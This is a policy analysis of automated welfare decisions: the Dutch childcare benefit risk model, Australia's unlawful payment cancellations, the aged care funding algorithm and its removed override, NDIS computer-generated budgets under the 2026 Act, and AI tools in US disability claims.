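In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk model that learned from past cases to select childcare benefit claims for officials to check. One of its indicators was whether the parent was a Dutch citizen. The model did not decide how much anyone owed, and the worst harm came from a strict reading of the law, under which a parent who could not prove a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document €500 of costs could owe the full €10,000. Biased selection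 therefore made some families more likely than others to face a rule that was ruinous for anyone it was applied to. Appeals were little help, because the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

### When the law changed and the software did not

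While the royal commission was under way, another automated system in Australia, the Targeted Compliance Framework, was unlawfully cancelling benefits. It penalises unemployed people who repeatedly miss requirements such as job searches and appointments. At the last stage, they lose their payment for four weeks and must apply again.

Before April 2022, the law said the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment if someone at that stage had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but came in later that day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that the software was never changed and still cancelled the payment automatically once an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The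 Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful.

Unlike Robodebt, this process still had an official, who decided whether there was an excuse. But nobody made the second decision that the law now required. Appeals about excuses could easily fail to reveal this, because the official might have judged the excuse correctly.

The error began with a misunderstanding inside the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Its policy staff assumed that the lawyers drafting the amendment knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. The department believed the amendment only reflected existing practice, so it changed nothing, and its quality checks missed the error. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte found in a separate review that the computer system's logic did not match the law or the policy, and it could not give assurance that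 the system's decisions were sound.

The unlawful cancellations continued until July 2024 and affected 964 people. Almost half were First Nations people, who made up about 16 percent of those using the employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people an average of about A$1,445. The Ombudsman judged the process unfair because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove what the government's mistake had cost them. Robodebt had placed much the same burden on the people it targeted.

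The number affected may be far larger. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) quotes an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, that the government illegally cancelled payments to about 310,000 people. This is the advocates' estimate, not an official finding, but the Ombudsman has also noted concerns about cancellations under a second power, used when people fail to reconnect with their employment service within four weeks.

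The government resumed cancellations under that second power on 26 October 2026. The power in the Ombudsman's finding remains paused until officials, rather than software, make the decisions. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Simon Duggan, who heads the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, expects that change in early 2027. He says that no power will return until its processes and software comply with the law. The 2022 amendments also required the department to adopt safeguards for digital services, covering matters such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Those safeguards were still in draft when cancellations resumed more than four years later, according to the department.

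## What happened when Australian aged care assessors lost their override?

The Australian government wrote another algorithm into law while officials were still repairing software that had cancelled benefits unlawfully. Support at Home, which pays for older people's home care, began on 1 November 2025. An assessor still visits each applicant and asks the questions, but an algorithm sets the funding level, and the assessor must accept the result even if it looks wrong. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had administered the system unreasonably.

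### From answers to a funding level

The assessor records the person's answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. It includes 11 clinical tests for areas such as memory, mobility and continence, which the assessor uses when relevant. The algorithm then evaluates three things in turn, according to emails and briefing notes that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law.

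The algorithm starts with a score for how much the person can do. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final draft of the new Aged Care Rules* (2025) defines this score as the total for most of the questions about everyday function plus a mobility test. Next, the algorithm adds up the answers to a recurring question in the assessment, "Is the need being met?" Help from relatives counts towards meeting a need. Finally, it accounts for "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of others with similar scores. Aged Care Decisions' *Support at Home Levels 1-8 Explained*, a guide from a company that matches people with care providers, gives examples including continence problems, loneliness, depression, memory problems and strain on a carer.

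The guide also explains which combinations lead to each of the eight levels. Level 8 has the largest budget.

| Help the person needs | Help the person is missing | Level without compounding factors | Level with compounding factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | Some | None (referred to another programme) | 1 |
| Some | Little or none | 1 | 2 |
| Some | Some | 2 | 3 |
| More | Little or none | 3 | 4 |
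| More | Some | 4 | 5 |
| A lot | Little or none | 5 | 6 |
| A lot | Some | 6 | 7 |
| A lot | Much | 7 | 8 |

Joan, an invented applicant, is 83 and has had a stroke. She needs more help than most applicants with washing, dressing and cooking. Her husband does nearly all of it and is exhausted. She has little unmet need, but the strain on her husband is a compounding factor, so the algorithm puts her on level 4. If he had already stopped doing some of these tasks, she would be on level 5.

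A person moves up one level if they are missing more help or have compounding factors, and two levels if they move into the next band of need. If the assessor had scored Joan as slightly more able, and this had moved her from "more" to "some", she would have got level 2. As in Arkansas, a judgment about a single task can make a large difference to someone close to a boundary.

A separate algorithm puts each person in a priority category, which affects how soon the money arrives. Some people get 60 percent of their budget while they wait for the rest, according to Aged Care Decisions. Two people on the same level may therefore receive different amounts of care for a time.

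In an October 2025 email, an official explained that the legal rules spelled out the first two steps but not the regression equations behind the compounding factors. Joan could add up her scores but not work out from the rules whether her husband's exhaustion should have moved her from level 3 to level 4.

### How the override disappeared

Early guidance promised assessors that they could override the algorithm. The department's plans also at first left room for human judgment. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review data from a trial of the questionnaire in 2023. Taylor Fry understood that further testing would help decide how much "final responsibility" for funding would stay with a person.

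The government decided in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget that assessors would not be able to override the funding level or the priority category, a Senate inquiry heard, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Assessors got their new instructions much later. On 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, officials planned to phone the organisations that employ assessors to tell them about a revised manual.

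Under the new manual, assessors could override the algorithm only to recommend a place in a residential home or short-term help such as end-of-life care. They could not move someone from level 3 to level 4. The software still had an override button and prompted them for a reason, but the department planned to monitor who used it and raise any misuse with the assessment organisations. These organisations hold five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

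The department gave a legal reason for removing the override. Under the Aged Care Act 2024, an official called an assessment delegate formally decides each person's level, and must follow the criteria that section 81-10 of the rules sets for every level. According to the briefing notes, that section does not allow an assessor to recommend, or a delegate to approve, any ongoing level except the algorithm's. The department blacked out its legal advice before releasing the emails, so outsiders cannot check how firmly its lawyers agreed.

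This explains why assessors had to obey the rules, but not why the government wrote rules without an exception. Officials argued in the briefing notes that fairness required giving people with similar needs the same funding. In the parts the department released, they did not describe the change as a way to save money. Cost may still have mattered. The government made the decision while preparing a budget, which doesn't prove a motive on its own, but the department also used the trial data to estimate costs, and spending is easier to predict when nobody can change the results.

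Officials prepared answers to likely objections. If critics said they were "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", the prepared answer was that assessors would use that judgment when filling in the questionnaire. If asked whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people, the answer was no, although assessors should consider using culturally appropriate tests. In the Senate inquiry, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors was if they could not change the outcome.

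### What the review figures can show

People who disagree with their level can ask the department in writing to review it, usually within 28 days. They made 989 requests under the new system, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them. Aged Care Guide, a directory and news site, reports the outcomes.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
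| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers changed the original result in 132 of the 224 cases they decided on the merits, or 59 percent. That rate is high and close to Idaho's 62 percent, but both figures cover only people who were unhappy enough to ask for a review.

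Dividing 132 by the number of people assessed would mislead in the other direction, because it would make errors look very rare. The 132 changed decisions could come from 1,000 wrong ones, if about one in eight of the people affected won a review, or from 20,000, if only one in 150 did. Many applicants are frail or have memory problems, and a person who has waited a long time for help may well accept too little of it rather than ask for a review.

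The steep rise in requests is also hard to interpret. The programme was new, newspapers were writing about it, and an assessor who could once have corrected a level on the spot now had to tell the client to ask for a review. All of this would increase requests even if the algorithm were as accurate as the assessors had been. The figures also don't show why 215 people withdrew. They may have accepted an explanation, got a new assessment, given up or died.

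A more serious problem with using reviews to judge the algorithm is that reviewers appear to be bound by the same rules as assessors. If Joan's assessor recorded that she can dress herself when she can't, a reviewer can correct the answer and her level may change. But if every answer is right and level 4 is still too low for her, a reviewer who follows the rules will affirm it. Some of the 92 affirmed decisions may therefore be clinically wrong, and the figures mostly measure mistakes in the answers rather than in the formula.

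A better estimate would come from having experienced clinicians assess a random sample of several hundred people without seeing the algorithm's results. Researchers could then compare the clinicians' assessments with the algorithm's. Some people would need assessments from two clinicians, because clinicians disagree with one another and not every difference is the algorithm's mistake.

### The government's defence

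The government argues that funding for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it consistently and equitably. As in the United States, this is a serious argument, because a generous assessor uses up money that others need, and before November 2025 an older Australian's funding could depend on which assessor they got.

The government also released 83,000 additional places in 2025–26 and another 32,000 for the following year, according to the trade news site Aged Care Insite. If assessors could raise levels freely, the same money would support fewer people.

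The department says the algorithm has a strong evidence base. It cites 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). But Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate hearing learned the department had never trialled the algorithm before introducing it. Both statements can be true because the 2023 trial collected answers the department could use to build an algorithm and did not test how well the finished algorithm set people's funding.

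The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the trial to see whether the data from 22,002 assessments was good enough to build a classification system that would work alongside human decisions in its first year. The firm did not review the modelling, and wrote that it was outside its scope to examine whether the system would perform well enough to "remove the role of a human decision-maker". It thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine anyone's funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

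The trial produced the least data on some of the conditions that make care complicated. Fewer than 3 percent of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale. Assessors also seldom used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Taylor Fry thought the incontinence and depression figures were probably low because few people met the criteria for those tests. That is plausible, and the 200,000 later assessments may have filled the gaps. But continence, depression and memory are all among the compounding factors, the part of the algorithm that the rules do not spell out.

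Those later assessments could also help settle the argument about the override, because assessors could still depart from the algorithm in 2024–25. The department could compare its algorithm's results with what assessors recommended that year to find out how often the two differed and whether the algorithm tended to give less.

When a result is wrong, the department has pointed to the information assessors enter. The independent MP Monique Ryan replied that this "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Bad answers do produce bad results, and a delegate has 42 days to request correction of an error. But correcting answers cannot help when the questionnaire leaves out something important about a person. The arrangement also gives an assessor who is sure that a client needs more help a reason to overstate the client's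 needs in the answers. If many assessors do that, the department will lose the consistency it wanted, and the data it uses to improve the algorithm will become less accurate.

The department also says it is not aware of anyone using AI to conduct these assessments and has no plans to introduce it (The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*). The algorithm is rule-based, which makes it easier to check if people can see the rules, but its result binds Joan as much as an AI's would.

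Combining the results of 11 clinical tests does not necessarily compound their errors, contrary to an analysis of the algorithm in Aged Care Insite. Random errors partly cancel out when scores are added together, so combining tests can make the total more reliable. Errors do accumulate if they all point in the same direction, for instance if proud people understate their difficulties in every section. A stronger criticism in the same analysis is that no studies have examined how well these assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare.

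### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The Human Rights Commissioner and the Age Discrimination Commissioner welcomed it and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review (Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026)).

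The report came out on 26 October. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman was concerned that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and confirmed that the law gave assessors no power to do so. Public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The department had also failed to comply with two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations, which called for automated decisions to be transparent and open to review, and for a body to audit them.

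The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official considering the same royal commission recommendation had written in an email that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions can be true. The official meant that the algorithm was simple enough for an expert to follow, while the Ombudsman was concerned that people outside the department, including those the algorithm classified, did not have enough information to follow it.

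The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results. That is the right test, because an expert who can enter Joan's answers and get level 4 can also find out which answers mattered and look for mistakes in the software. A general description in plain language would help Joan understand her letter, but an expert could not use it to find a coding error like the one in Arkansas.

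The Ombudsman noted that the trials and consultations in the department's evidence had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This weakens the claim that 22,000 trials support the current system, although the data still have some value.

The Ombudsman's criticism was that the government had bound assessors to results that they could not correct and the public could not check. That criticism would apply even if the algorithm turned out to be accurate for nearly everyone. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so its report is not proof that the algorithm underfunds older people.

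The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed instead to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

### The arguments over a front-line override

An assessor who has visited Joan at home may know things that the questions don't cover, such as that her husband is about to have surgery or that he plays down how often she falls. An override lets the assessor act on this immediately. Otherwise, Joan has to read her letter, realise that the level is too low, write to the department within 28 days and wait. People with dementia and no relatives nearby are the least likely to manage this and the most at risk from a wrong level.

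Overrides can also expose faults in the software. One changed result might reflect an assessor's opinion, but if assessors across the country keep raising the level for people with the same illness, the formula is probably wrong. Arkansas discovered its error with cerebral palsy only through litigation. If its nurses had been able to override results and record their reasons, the department might have noticed a pattern much sooner.

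However, overrides cost money and can be unfair. Suppose a programme supports 10,000 people at an average of A$30,000 a year, and assessors raise the budgets of 5 percent of them by A$8,000 each. That costs A$4 million, enough to support another 133 people. The money is well spent if those 500 people need more than the algorithm gave them, but not if they got it because they had persuasive families or soft-hearted assessors. West Virginia's programme overspent while its contractor routinely approved increases.

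Both sides can point to the Dutch disability scheme, where overrides helped low earners but left outcomes partly dependent on the assessor.

The department could reduce these risks without banning overrides. It could require a written reason, have a second clinician approve any large change, allow changes in both directions and publish how often each assessment organisation makes them. Much of this would be easy to introduce, because the software already prompts for a reason and the department already monitors use of the button. Because nobody has measured the algorithm's error rate, a recorded and supervised override seems safer than none. The equity argument would be stronger if the department could show that the algorithm's mistakes were rare and small, since overrides would then bring less benefit for the same loss of consistency.

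### Parliament's response

*Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Ryan asked in Parliament in February 2026 whether the reforms were "robo aged care". Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, also compared the system to Robodebt. Both systems shifted work to individuals, who had to discover and prove mistakes that staff could previously correct. But Robodebt was unlawful from the start. Section 81-10 gives the aged care algorithm an explicit legal basis, so a tribunal or court cannot reject it in the same way, and critics have had to try to change the law.

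Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokesperson, then introduced a bill to restore the override. The bill would let assessors change a result they judged inaccurate and require letters to explain how the tool was used. It would also give everyone assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026). This right could help people who never asked for a review, but could also add many repeat assessments to a system in which more than 100,000 people were already waiting for a first one.

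The bill passed the Senate around the start of July, although the governing Labor Party opposed it. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, then promised to develop a separate form of human oversight for contested decisions, while the opposition argued that only legislation could guarantee such oversight (Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Labor later moved to shut down debate, and the bill stalled.

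In late November a parliamentary committee also recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithm and that the government review how much older people contribute towards their care (Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026)). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) describes the committee's report as an interim Senate report that called for immediate changes to the law and linked flawed scoring to severe delays in care.

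The government has so far preferred narrower changes. In June it announced priority access for people with motor neurone disease, which causes gradual paralysis and can progress quickly (Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026)). A fixed rule like this is fast and treats everyone with the diagnosis alike, but it doesn't help people with other illnesses that progress just as fast unless the government extends it to them. Priority access also shortens the wait for care without necessarily changing the funding level.

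A review route for exceptional circumstances is due to begin in January 2027. It may help people whose needs are too unusual for any questionnaire to capture. How much it helps anyone else will depend on how the government defines "exceptional". Idaho had the same problem with its "health and safety" test, which it never defined. If level 4 gives Joan and thousands of other stroke survivors slightly too little, her case is not exceptional. The Ombudsman's proposed test would still cover her, because it applies whenever the result is wrong for the person, however common her needs are.

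The government has also announced an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities. It expects to publish the report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027, so the route for exceptional cases will probably open before anyone knows how often the algorithm makes mistakes in ordinary cases.

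## How will computer-generated budgets work in Australia's disability scheme?

Australia will soon set disability budgets much as it sets aged care funding. From 1 April 2027, adults in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) will begin moving to plans whose budgets come from an interview and a fixed calculation. An official will still approve each plan but will have little power to change the amount. In August 2026, Parliament also passed a law that lets computers make some of the scheme's decisions, although setting the new budgets is not yet one of them.

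### From health reports to an interview

Until now, NDIS participants have largely relied on reports from health professionals to request funding, according to SBS. An official at the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme, considers which supports are reasonable and necessary, then builds a budget from their costs. The official can allow for unusual circumstances, but people who can pay for detailed reports have an advantage over those who can't.

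The new method starts with an interview based on the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs, or I-CAN. The Centre for Disability Studies developed I-CAN, and care organisations have used it for over 20 years, according to the NDIA's *a new way of planning*. The NDIS will use a modified version of I-CAN's sixth edition.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026) describes the assessment steps. An NDIA assessor asks about 12 areas of life, such as mobility, self-care, communication and mental health, and records how much support the person needs and how often. A second questionnaire covers housing, work and help from relatives. People with more complex needs may also have one or more of 23 targeted assessments, on subjects such as epilepsy and home modifications. The assessor goes over the answers with the participant,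 who later receives a copy of the report.

The NDIA then works out an amount for each type of support the person needs. There are 18 types, and the calculation varies.

| Support | How the NDIA would set the amount |
|---|---|
| Complex home modifications | Quotes from suppliers |
| Manual wheelchair | A standard market price |
| Help with daily activities | Hours needed, multiplied by an hourly price |
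| Behaviour support | Set funding levels |

People in remote areas get larger budgets. Help from relatives can reduce a person's budget, depending on how often the relatives help and how long they can keep doing so.

Nadia, an invented participant, is 29, has a spinal cord injury and lives with her mother. She needs three hours of help a day, and her mother provides one of them. Suppose that a support worker costs A$70 an hour and the NDIA deducts all of her mother's help:

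budget for help at home = (3 − 1) hours × 365 days × A$70 = A$51,100 a year

If the assessor had decided that her mother could not keep this up, the budget would have been A$76,650.

The government postponed the start of computer-generated budgets to April 2027 after a public consultation, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules public consultation on new framework planning* (2026). Early reports and the NDIA's description of the new method give the earlier date of mid-2026. Participants will move to the new system gradually, and the department expects to have moved them all by December 2030. They keep their current plans until the NDIA approves new ones.

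### How much discretion staff will keep

The NDIA promises that "real people" will always approve plans. But the law requires these officials to calculate the budget from the assessment, using a method set out in rules. An official who thinks that A$51,100 is too little for Nadia can't enter a higher figure, but can check that the assessment report is complete, discuss her concerns and arrange a replacement assessment. The rules will set out when a replacement is appropriate.

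An NDIA spokesperson said I-CAN was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) disagreed in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, written for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. They argued that a person's involvement makes a system less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome. They are right about the budgets, because officials must adopt the calculated result.

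Staff will still exercise judgment during the interview. In this example, their view on whether Nadia's mother can keep helping is worth A$25,550 a year. Officials will have less discretion later in the process. For community activities, the department proposes to give eligible people a default amount instead of one that an official chooses. A late amendment to the 2026 law lets the NDIA's chief executive reduce a new budget after the calculation, but only for someone who has received compensation, and it doesn't allow increases.

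### What the 2026 Act lets a computer decide

The new law received final approval on 20 August 2026, according to NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026). Under the law, the chief executive may arrange for computers to pay or refuse claims, apply maximum prices and sort the supports in existing plans into groups, according to the government's guide, Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The agency already uses computers for many of the more than 660,000 claims it processes each day, which means much of the change gives legal authority to an existing practice.

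The power over existing plans may be wider than the memorandum suggests, because it covers the whole of section 33, which sets out what these plans must contain. In June, the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) described the power as allowing computers to approve existing-style plans, not just sort the supports in them.

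The minister can add other decisions to the list, but Parliament can veto the additions. The government left out the sections on new budgets because it had not yet decided whether or how a computer should make those decisions. It is also considering automatic checks of applicants' age and residency.

A computer may exercise discretion or make an evaluative judgment only under a written procedure. The procedure must describe circumstances that a computer can identify objectively and the result that always follows from them. A person decides any other case. In the memorandum's example, a computer could automatically approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan.

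Brennan and colleagues believed that no earlier Australian law had explicitly authorised automated discretion. The written procedure reduces the risk because, in practice, the computer applies a fixed rule. But officials still have to recognise which questions are objective. Since December 2026, people have generally had 90 days to claim for a support, with late claims allowed in exceptional circumstances. A computer can count the days, but deciding whether a stay in hospital excuses a claim on day 95 requires judgment. A careful procedure would therefore send late claims to an official instead of refusing them all.

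### What changed before the law passed

Brennan and colleagues commented on the bill in May, before Parliament amended it. The House of Representatives made two relevant changes on 1 July, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). InDaily Qld's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026) reported that the government then announced 63 more amendments hours before the Senate's final vote. None of those summarised in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) concerns automation.

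| Provision | Bill in May | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a computer may make (section 59C) | Claims, price limits and parts of existing plans, plus any the minister adds | No change |
| Discretion (sections 59B and 59D) | Allowed under a written procedure | Still allowed, but the NDIA must publish the proposed procedure seven days before adopting it |
| Replacing a computer's decision (section 59B) | Only the chief executive may do so | No change |
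| Notice (section 59E) | Where the law already requires a notice, it must say that a computer took the action | No change |
| Independent review of the new law (section 4) | None | Required |

Most of the institute's criticisms therefore still apply. Its complaint that all the government's examples of automation involved refusing claims no longer applies, because the revised memorandum includes the equipment approval. The institute also feared that people might lose the right to an internal review. According to the memorandum, the law treats a computer's decision as the chief executive's own, with the same review rights as before, and allows the chief executive to review it personally.

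The limit on who may replace a decision is a more serious problem. Even if only one claim in 10,000 went wrong, there would be about 66 errors a day. Brennan and colleagues warned of a bottleneck in the chief executive's office, and noted that the bill did not oblige the chief executive to consider anyone's request. Many people may be able to use an ordinary review instead. But the law does not create review rights where none existed, so for some actions the chief executive may be the only person who can correct a mistake. The correction can at least take effect from the date of the original decision.

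The notice must state that a computer was involved, but section 59E does not require it to explain how the computer produced the result. The decision still stands if the NDIA fails to mention the computer's involvement or if the chief executive fails to take reasonable steps to make sure that the computer operates lawfully. The government argues that thousands of daily payments would otherwise be open to doubt. That is a good reason to protect payments, but the rule also protects refusals. People can still ask a court to overturn a decision that is unlawful for another reason.

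The NDIA must also publish a statement about the automation it uses, and its annual report must include information about the decisions the chief executive replaced. That information could help reveal a faulty program, but it will not include mistakes that nobody reports.

These safeguards apply only when a computer takes the action itself. According to the memorandum, a program can do calculations or recommend an outcome to an official without any special legal authority. If staff used a machine-learning model or an LLM to draft a plan and an official then approved it, the automation provisions would not require the NDIA to publish a procedure or tell the participant. The same gap affects the new budgets, even though they are calculated from fixed prices, hours and funding levels. Nadia's notice would not have to mention a computer, because an official formally approved her plan.

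### Why an appeal may lead back to the same result

A participant who disagrees with a plan can currently ask the NDIA for an internal review. The reviewer can confirm, change or replace the decision, generally within 90 days, according to the Queensland Law Handbook (2025). The participant then has 28 days to apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can change the funding in the plan.

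The figure sometimes cited for the share of NDIS appeals that succeed, 73 percent, is hard to interpret unless it separates tribunal rulings from cases the agency settled beforehand, and partial funding increases from full ones. Like the review figures from Idaho and aged care, it also can't be used as an error rate for the whole scheme.

People with new plans will keep the right to go to the tribunal, but it may be able to do much less for them. The department has described the assessment as "an input into the decision to approve a plan", so participants cannot appeal against the assessment itself. Brennan and colleagues concluded that the tribunal could no longer change the budget and could only order another assessment. They cited a Guardian report that the NDIA had received legal advice to the same effect. This limit comes from the new planning system and its proposed rules, so the August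 amendments on automation did not affect it. The department has not finished the rules and could still give the tribunal more power.

A new assessment can correct some mistakes. If the first assessor wrongly recorded that Nadia's mother could keep helping, a second could correct the record and her budget would rise. But suppose the method allows half an hour each day for getting out of bed and dressing, and Nadia needs an hour because of her muscle spasms. At A$70 an hour, her budget would be A$12,775 a year short. A second assessment wouldn't fix this, because the method would still allow half an hour even if the assessor recorded her needs perfectly.

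Under the current system, a tribunal member who accepted evidence from Nadia's therapist could add the missing time. If Brennan and colleagues are right about the new plans, the member could agree that Nadia needs an hour but would have no power to fund it.

Nadia would also struggle to get an early reassessment from the NDIA, because the 2026 law requires a significant and ongoing change in a person's needs or circumstances. Her budget was wrong from the start, but her needs and circumstances have not changed. If the NDIA does not answer a request for reassessment within 90 days, the law treats it as refused, which at least allows the person to seek a review.

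According to InDaily Qld, the law lets the minister cut funding for community participation across whole groups of existing plans, and participants cannot appeal against those cuts. Some people who need constant care can ask the NDIA to restore funding for that care.

### The case for the new method and the objections

The government's main argument is consistency, as it was for aged care. It also promises simpler plans that last up to five years, more freedom over how to spend the money and less need for expensive reports. These are real benefits, especially for people who cannot afford private assessments. But many people with complex needs will still need reports, because most of the targeted assessments draw on them. Longer plans also prolong mistakes. If Nadia's shortfall lasted for five years, it would cost her A$63,875.

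The government also wants to slow the growth in spending. The Parliamentary Library says that the government expects its wider NDIS reforms to save A$37.8 billion over four years, and that the minister must consider the scheme's financial sustainability when setting the rules for new budgets. A fixed method makes spending easier to control, since a small change to an hourly allowance affects everyone who needs that kind of help. This makes independent testing more important, though it doesn't mean that the budgets will be too low.

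Disability organisations doubt that the tool is ready. Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, told the government in March that nobody had tested the assessment for validity, accessibility or cultural safety with autistic people. The department describes the method as "independently validated". Both could be right if researchers validated an earlier version of I-CAN with other groups. Even a valid measure of someone's needs would not show that the NDIA budgets enough money to meet them.

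In September, Weisenberger's *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (2026) reported that the algorithm still lacked validation and approval from the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices. Approval would not settle the question of money.

In *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), People with Disability Australia asked Parliament to prohibit automated decision-making. A complete ban would probably delay routine payments that participants rely on. Brennan and colleagues proposed a narrower rule that would bar computers from exercising discretion unless the result clearly benefits the person. Under that rule, a computer could approve the cheap piece of equipment, but only an official could decide that a stay in hospital did not excuse a late claim. Parliament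 adopted neither proposal.

Respondents to the first consultation wanted to see the scores and weightings behind the budgets, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS rules public consultation new framework planning how feedback was actioned* (2026). The department promised details of the calculations and draft rules later in 2026, after more testing. Georgia van Toorn, an NDIS researcher quoted by the Parliamentary Library, argues that the algorithm, its modelling and any training data should be open to scrutiny.

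The NDIA is holding mock assessments with participants to find out whether the resulting budgets suit their needs. The aged care trial did not test this. As in aged care, the most useful check would be a blind comparison, in this case between the computer-generated budgets and those that experienced planners would set. If the NDIA published the differences for each type of disability before April, it could correct the method before anyone's funding depended on it.

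The government's documents are inconsistent about when an independent review of the 2026 law will take place. The department says 2029, but the memorandum links it to another review that must start in October 2027, when the first participants will have had their new budgets for only about six months.

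## Where is AI already used in disability claims?

Australia's new law exempts programs that only advise an official from most of the rules on automation. Nearly all the AI used in American disability claims is of this kind. At the Social Security Administration (SSA), software sorts applications, searches medical records and checks draft decisions, but an examiner or a judge still decides who gets benefits. The agency is now adding LLMs to summarise evidence and help draft rulings, which brings AI much closer to the decision.

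### What the Social Security Administration uses

A Social Security Administration (SSA) field office checks the non-medical requirements, such as work history or income. A state office then makes the first medical decision and handles any reconsideration before a hearing. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) describes the tools in use at these stages, and the SSA's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* lists planned additions.

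| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick Disability Determinations | Application form | A score that can move the claim up the queue | State examiner |
| Compassionate Allowances | Application naming a very severe condition | A flag for faster handling | State examiner |
| IMAGEN | Medical records | Evidence sorted so that key findings are easier to see | State examiner |
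| Insight | Draft or finished hearing decision | Possible weaknesses and inconsistencies | Judge or Appeals Council |
| LLM summaries in IMAGEN (planned) | Case evidence | A summary with links to the records | State examiner |
| Drafting tool (planned) | Hearing case | Help with a draft decision | Judge |

The Quick Disability Determinations model was trained on application forms from millions of earlier applicants. According to the Social Security Administration's AI inventory (2024), it flags claims that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available. A similar model picks out likely approvals among cases awaiting a hearing and refers them to judges or senior staff.

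Carl, an invented claimant, is 52 and can no longer work in a warehouse because of a back injury and depression. He had no health insurance until recently and has seen few doctors. Another applicant reports an aggressive cancer and names the hospital treating it. The model will probably pick the second application, even if a full review would find that both people qualify.

IMAGEN deals with a later problem, the size of the file. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance, one person's medical records can exceed 1,000 pages, and by one estimate half the evidence repeats reports of earlier visits. The software turns clinical text into data so that examiners can find relevant appointments, reports and lab results (ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*). Only some state examiners use it, and SSA wants to increase that number. The only performance measure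 SSA lists under this goal is the share of medical evidence it receives electronically, which does not measure whether IMAGEN finds the right pages.

Insight compares a judge's draft with the requirements in SSA's regulations. This is useful when a draft skips a required step or contradicts itself, but it is a weaker safeguard against a well-written decision based on an incomplete reading of the evidence.

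### The new LLM tools

In April 2025 SSA gave its staff a chatbot called the Agency Support Companion for writing, summarising, research and coding. It does not decide claims. Government Executive's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025) reported that the agency intended to use technology to make up for workforce cuts.

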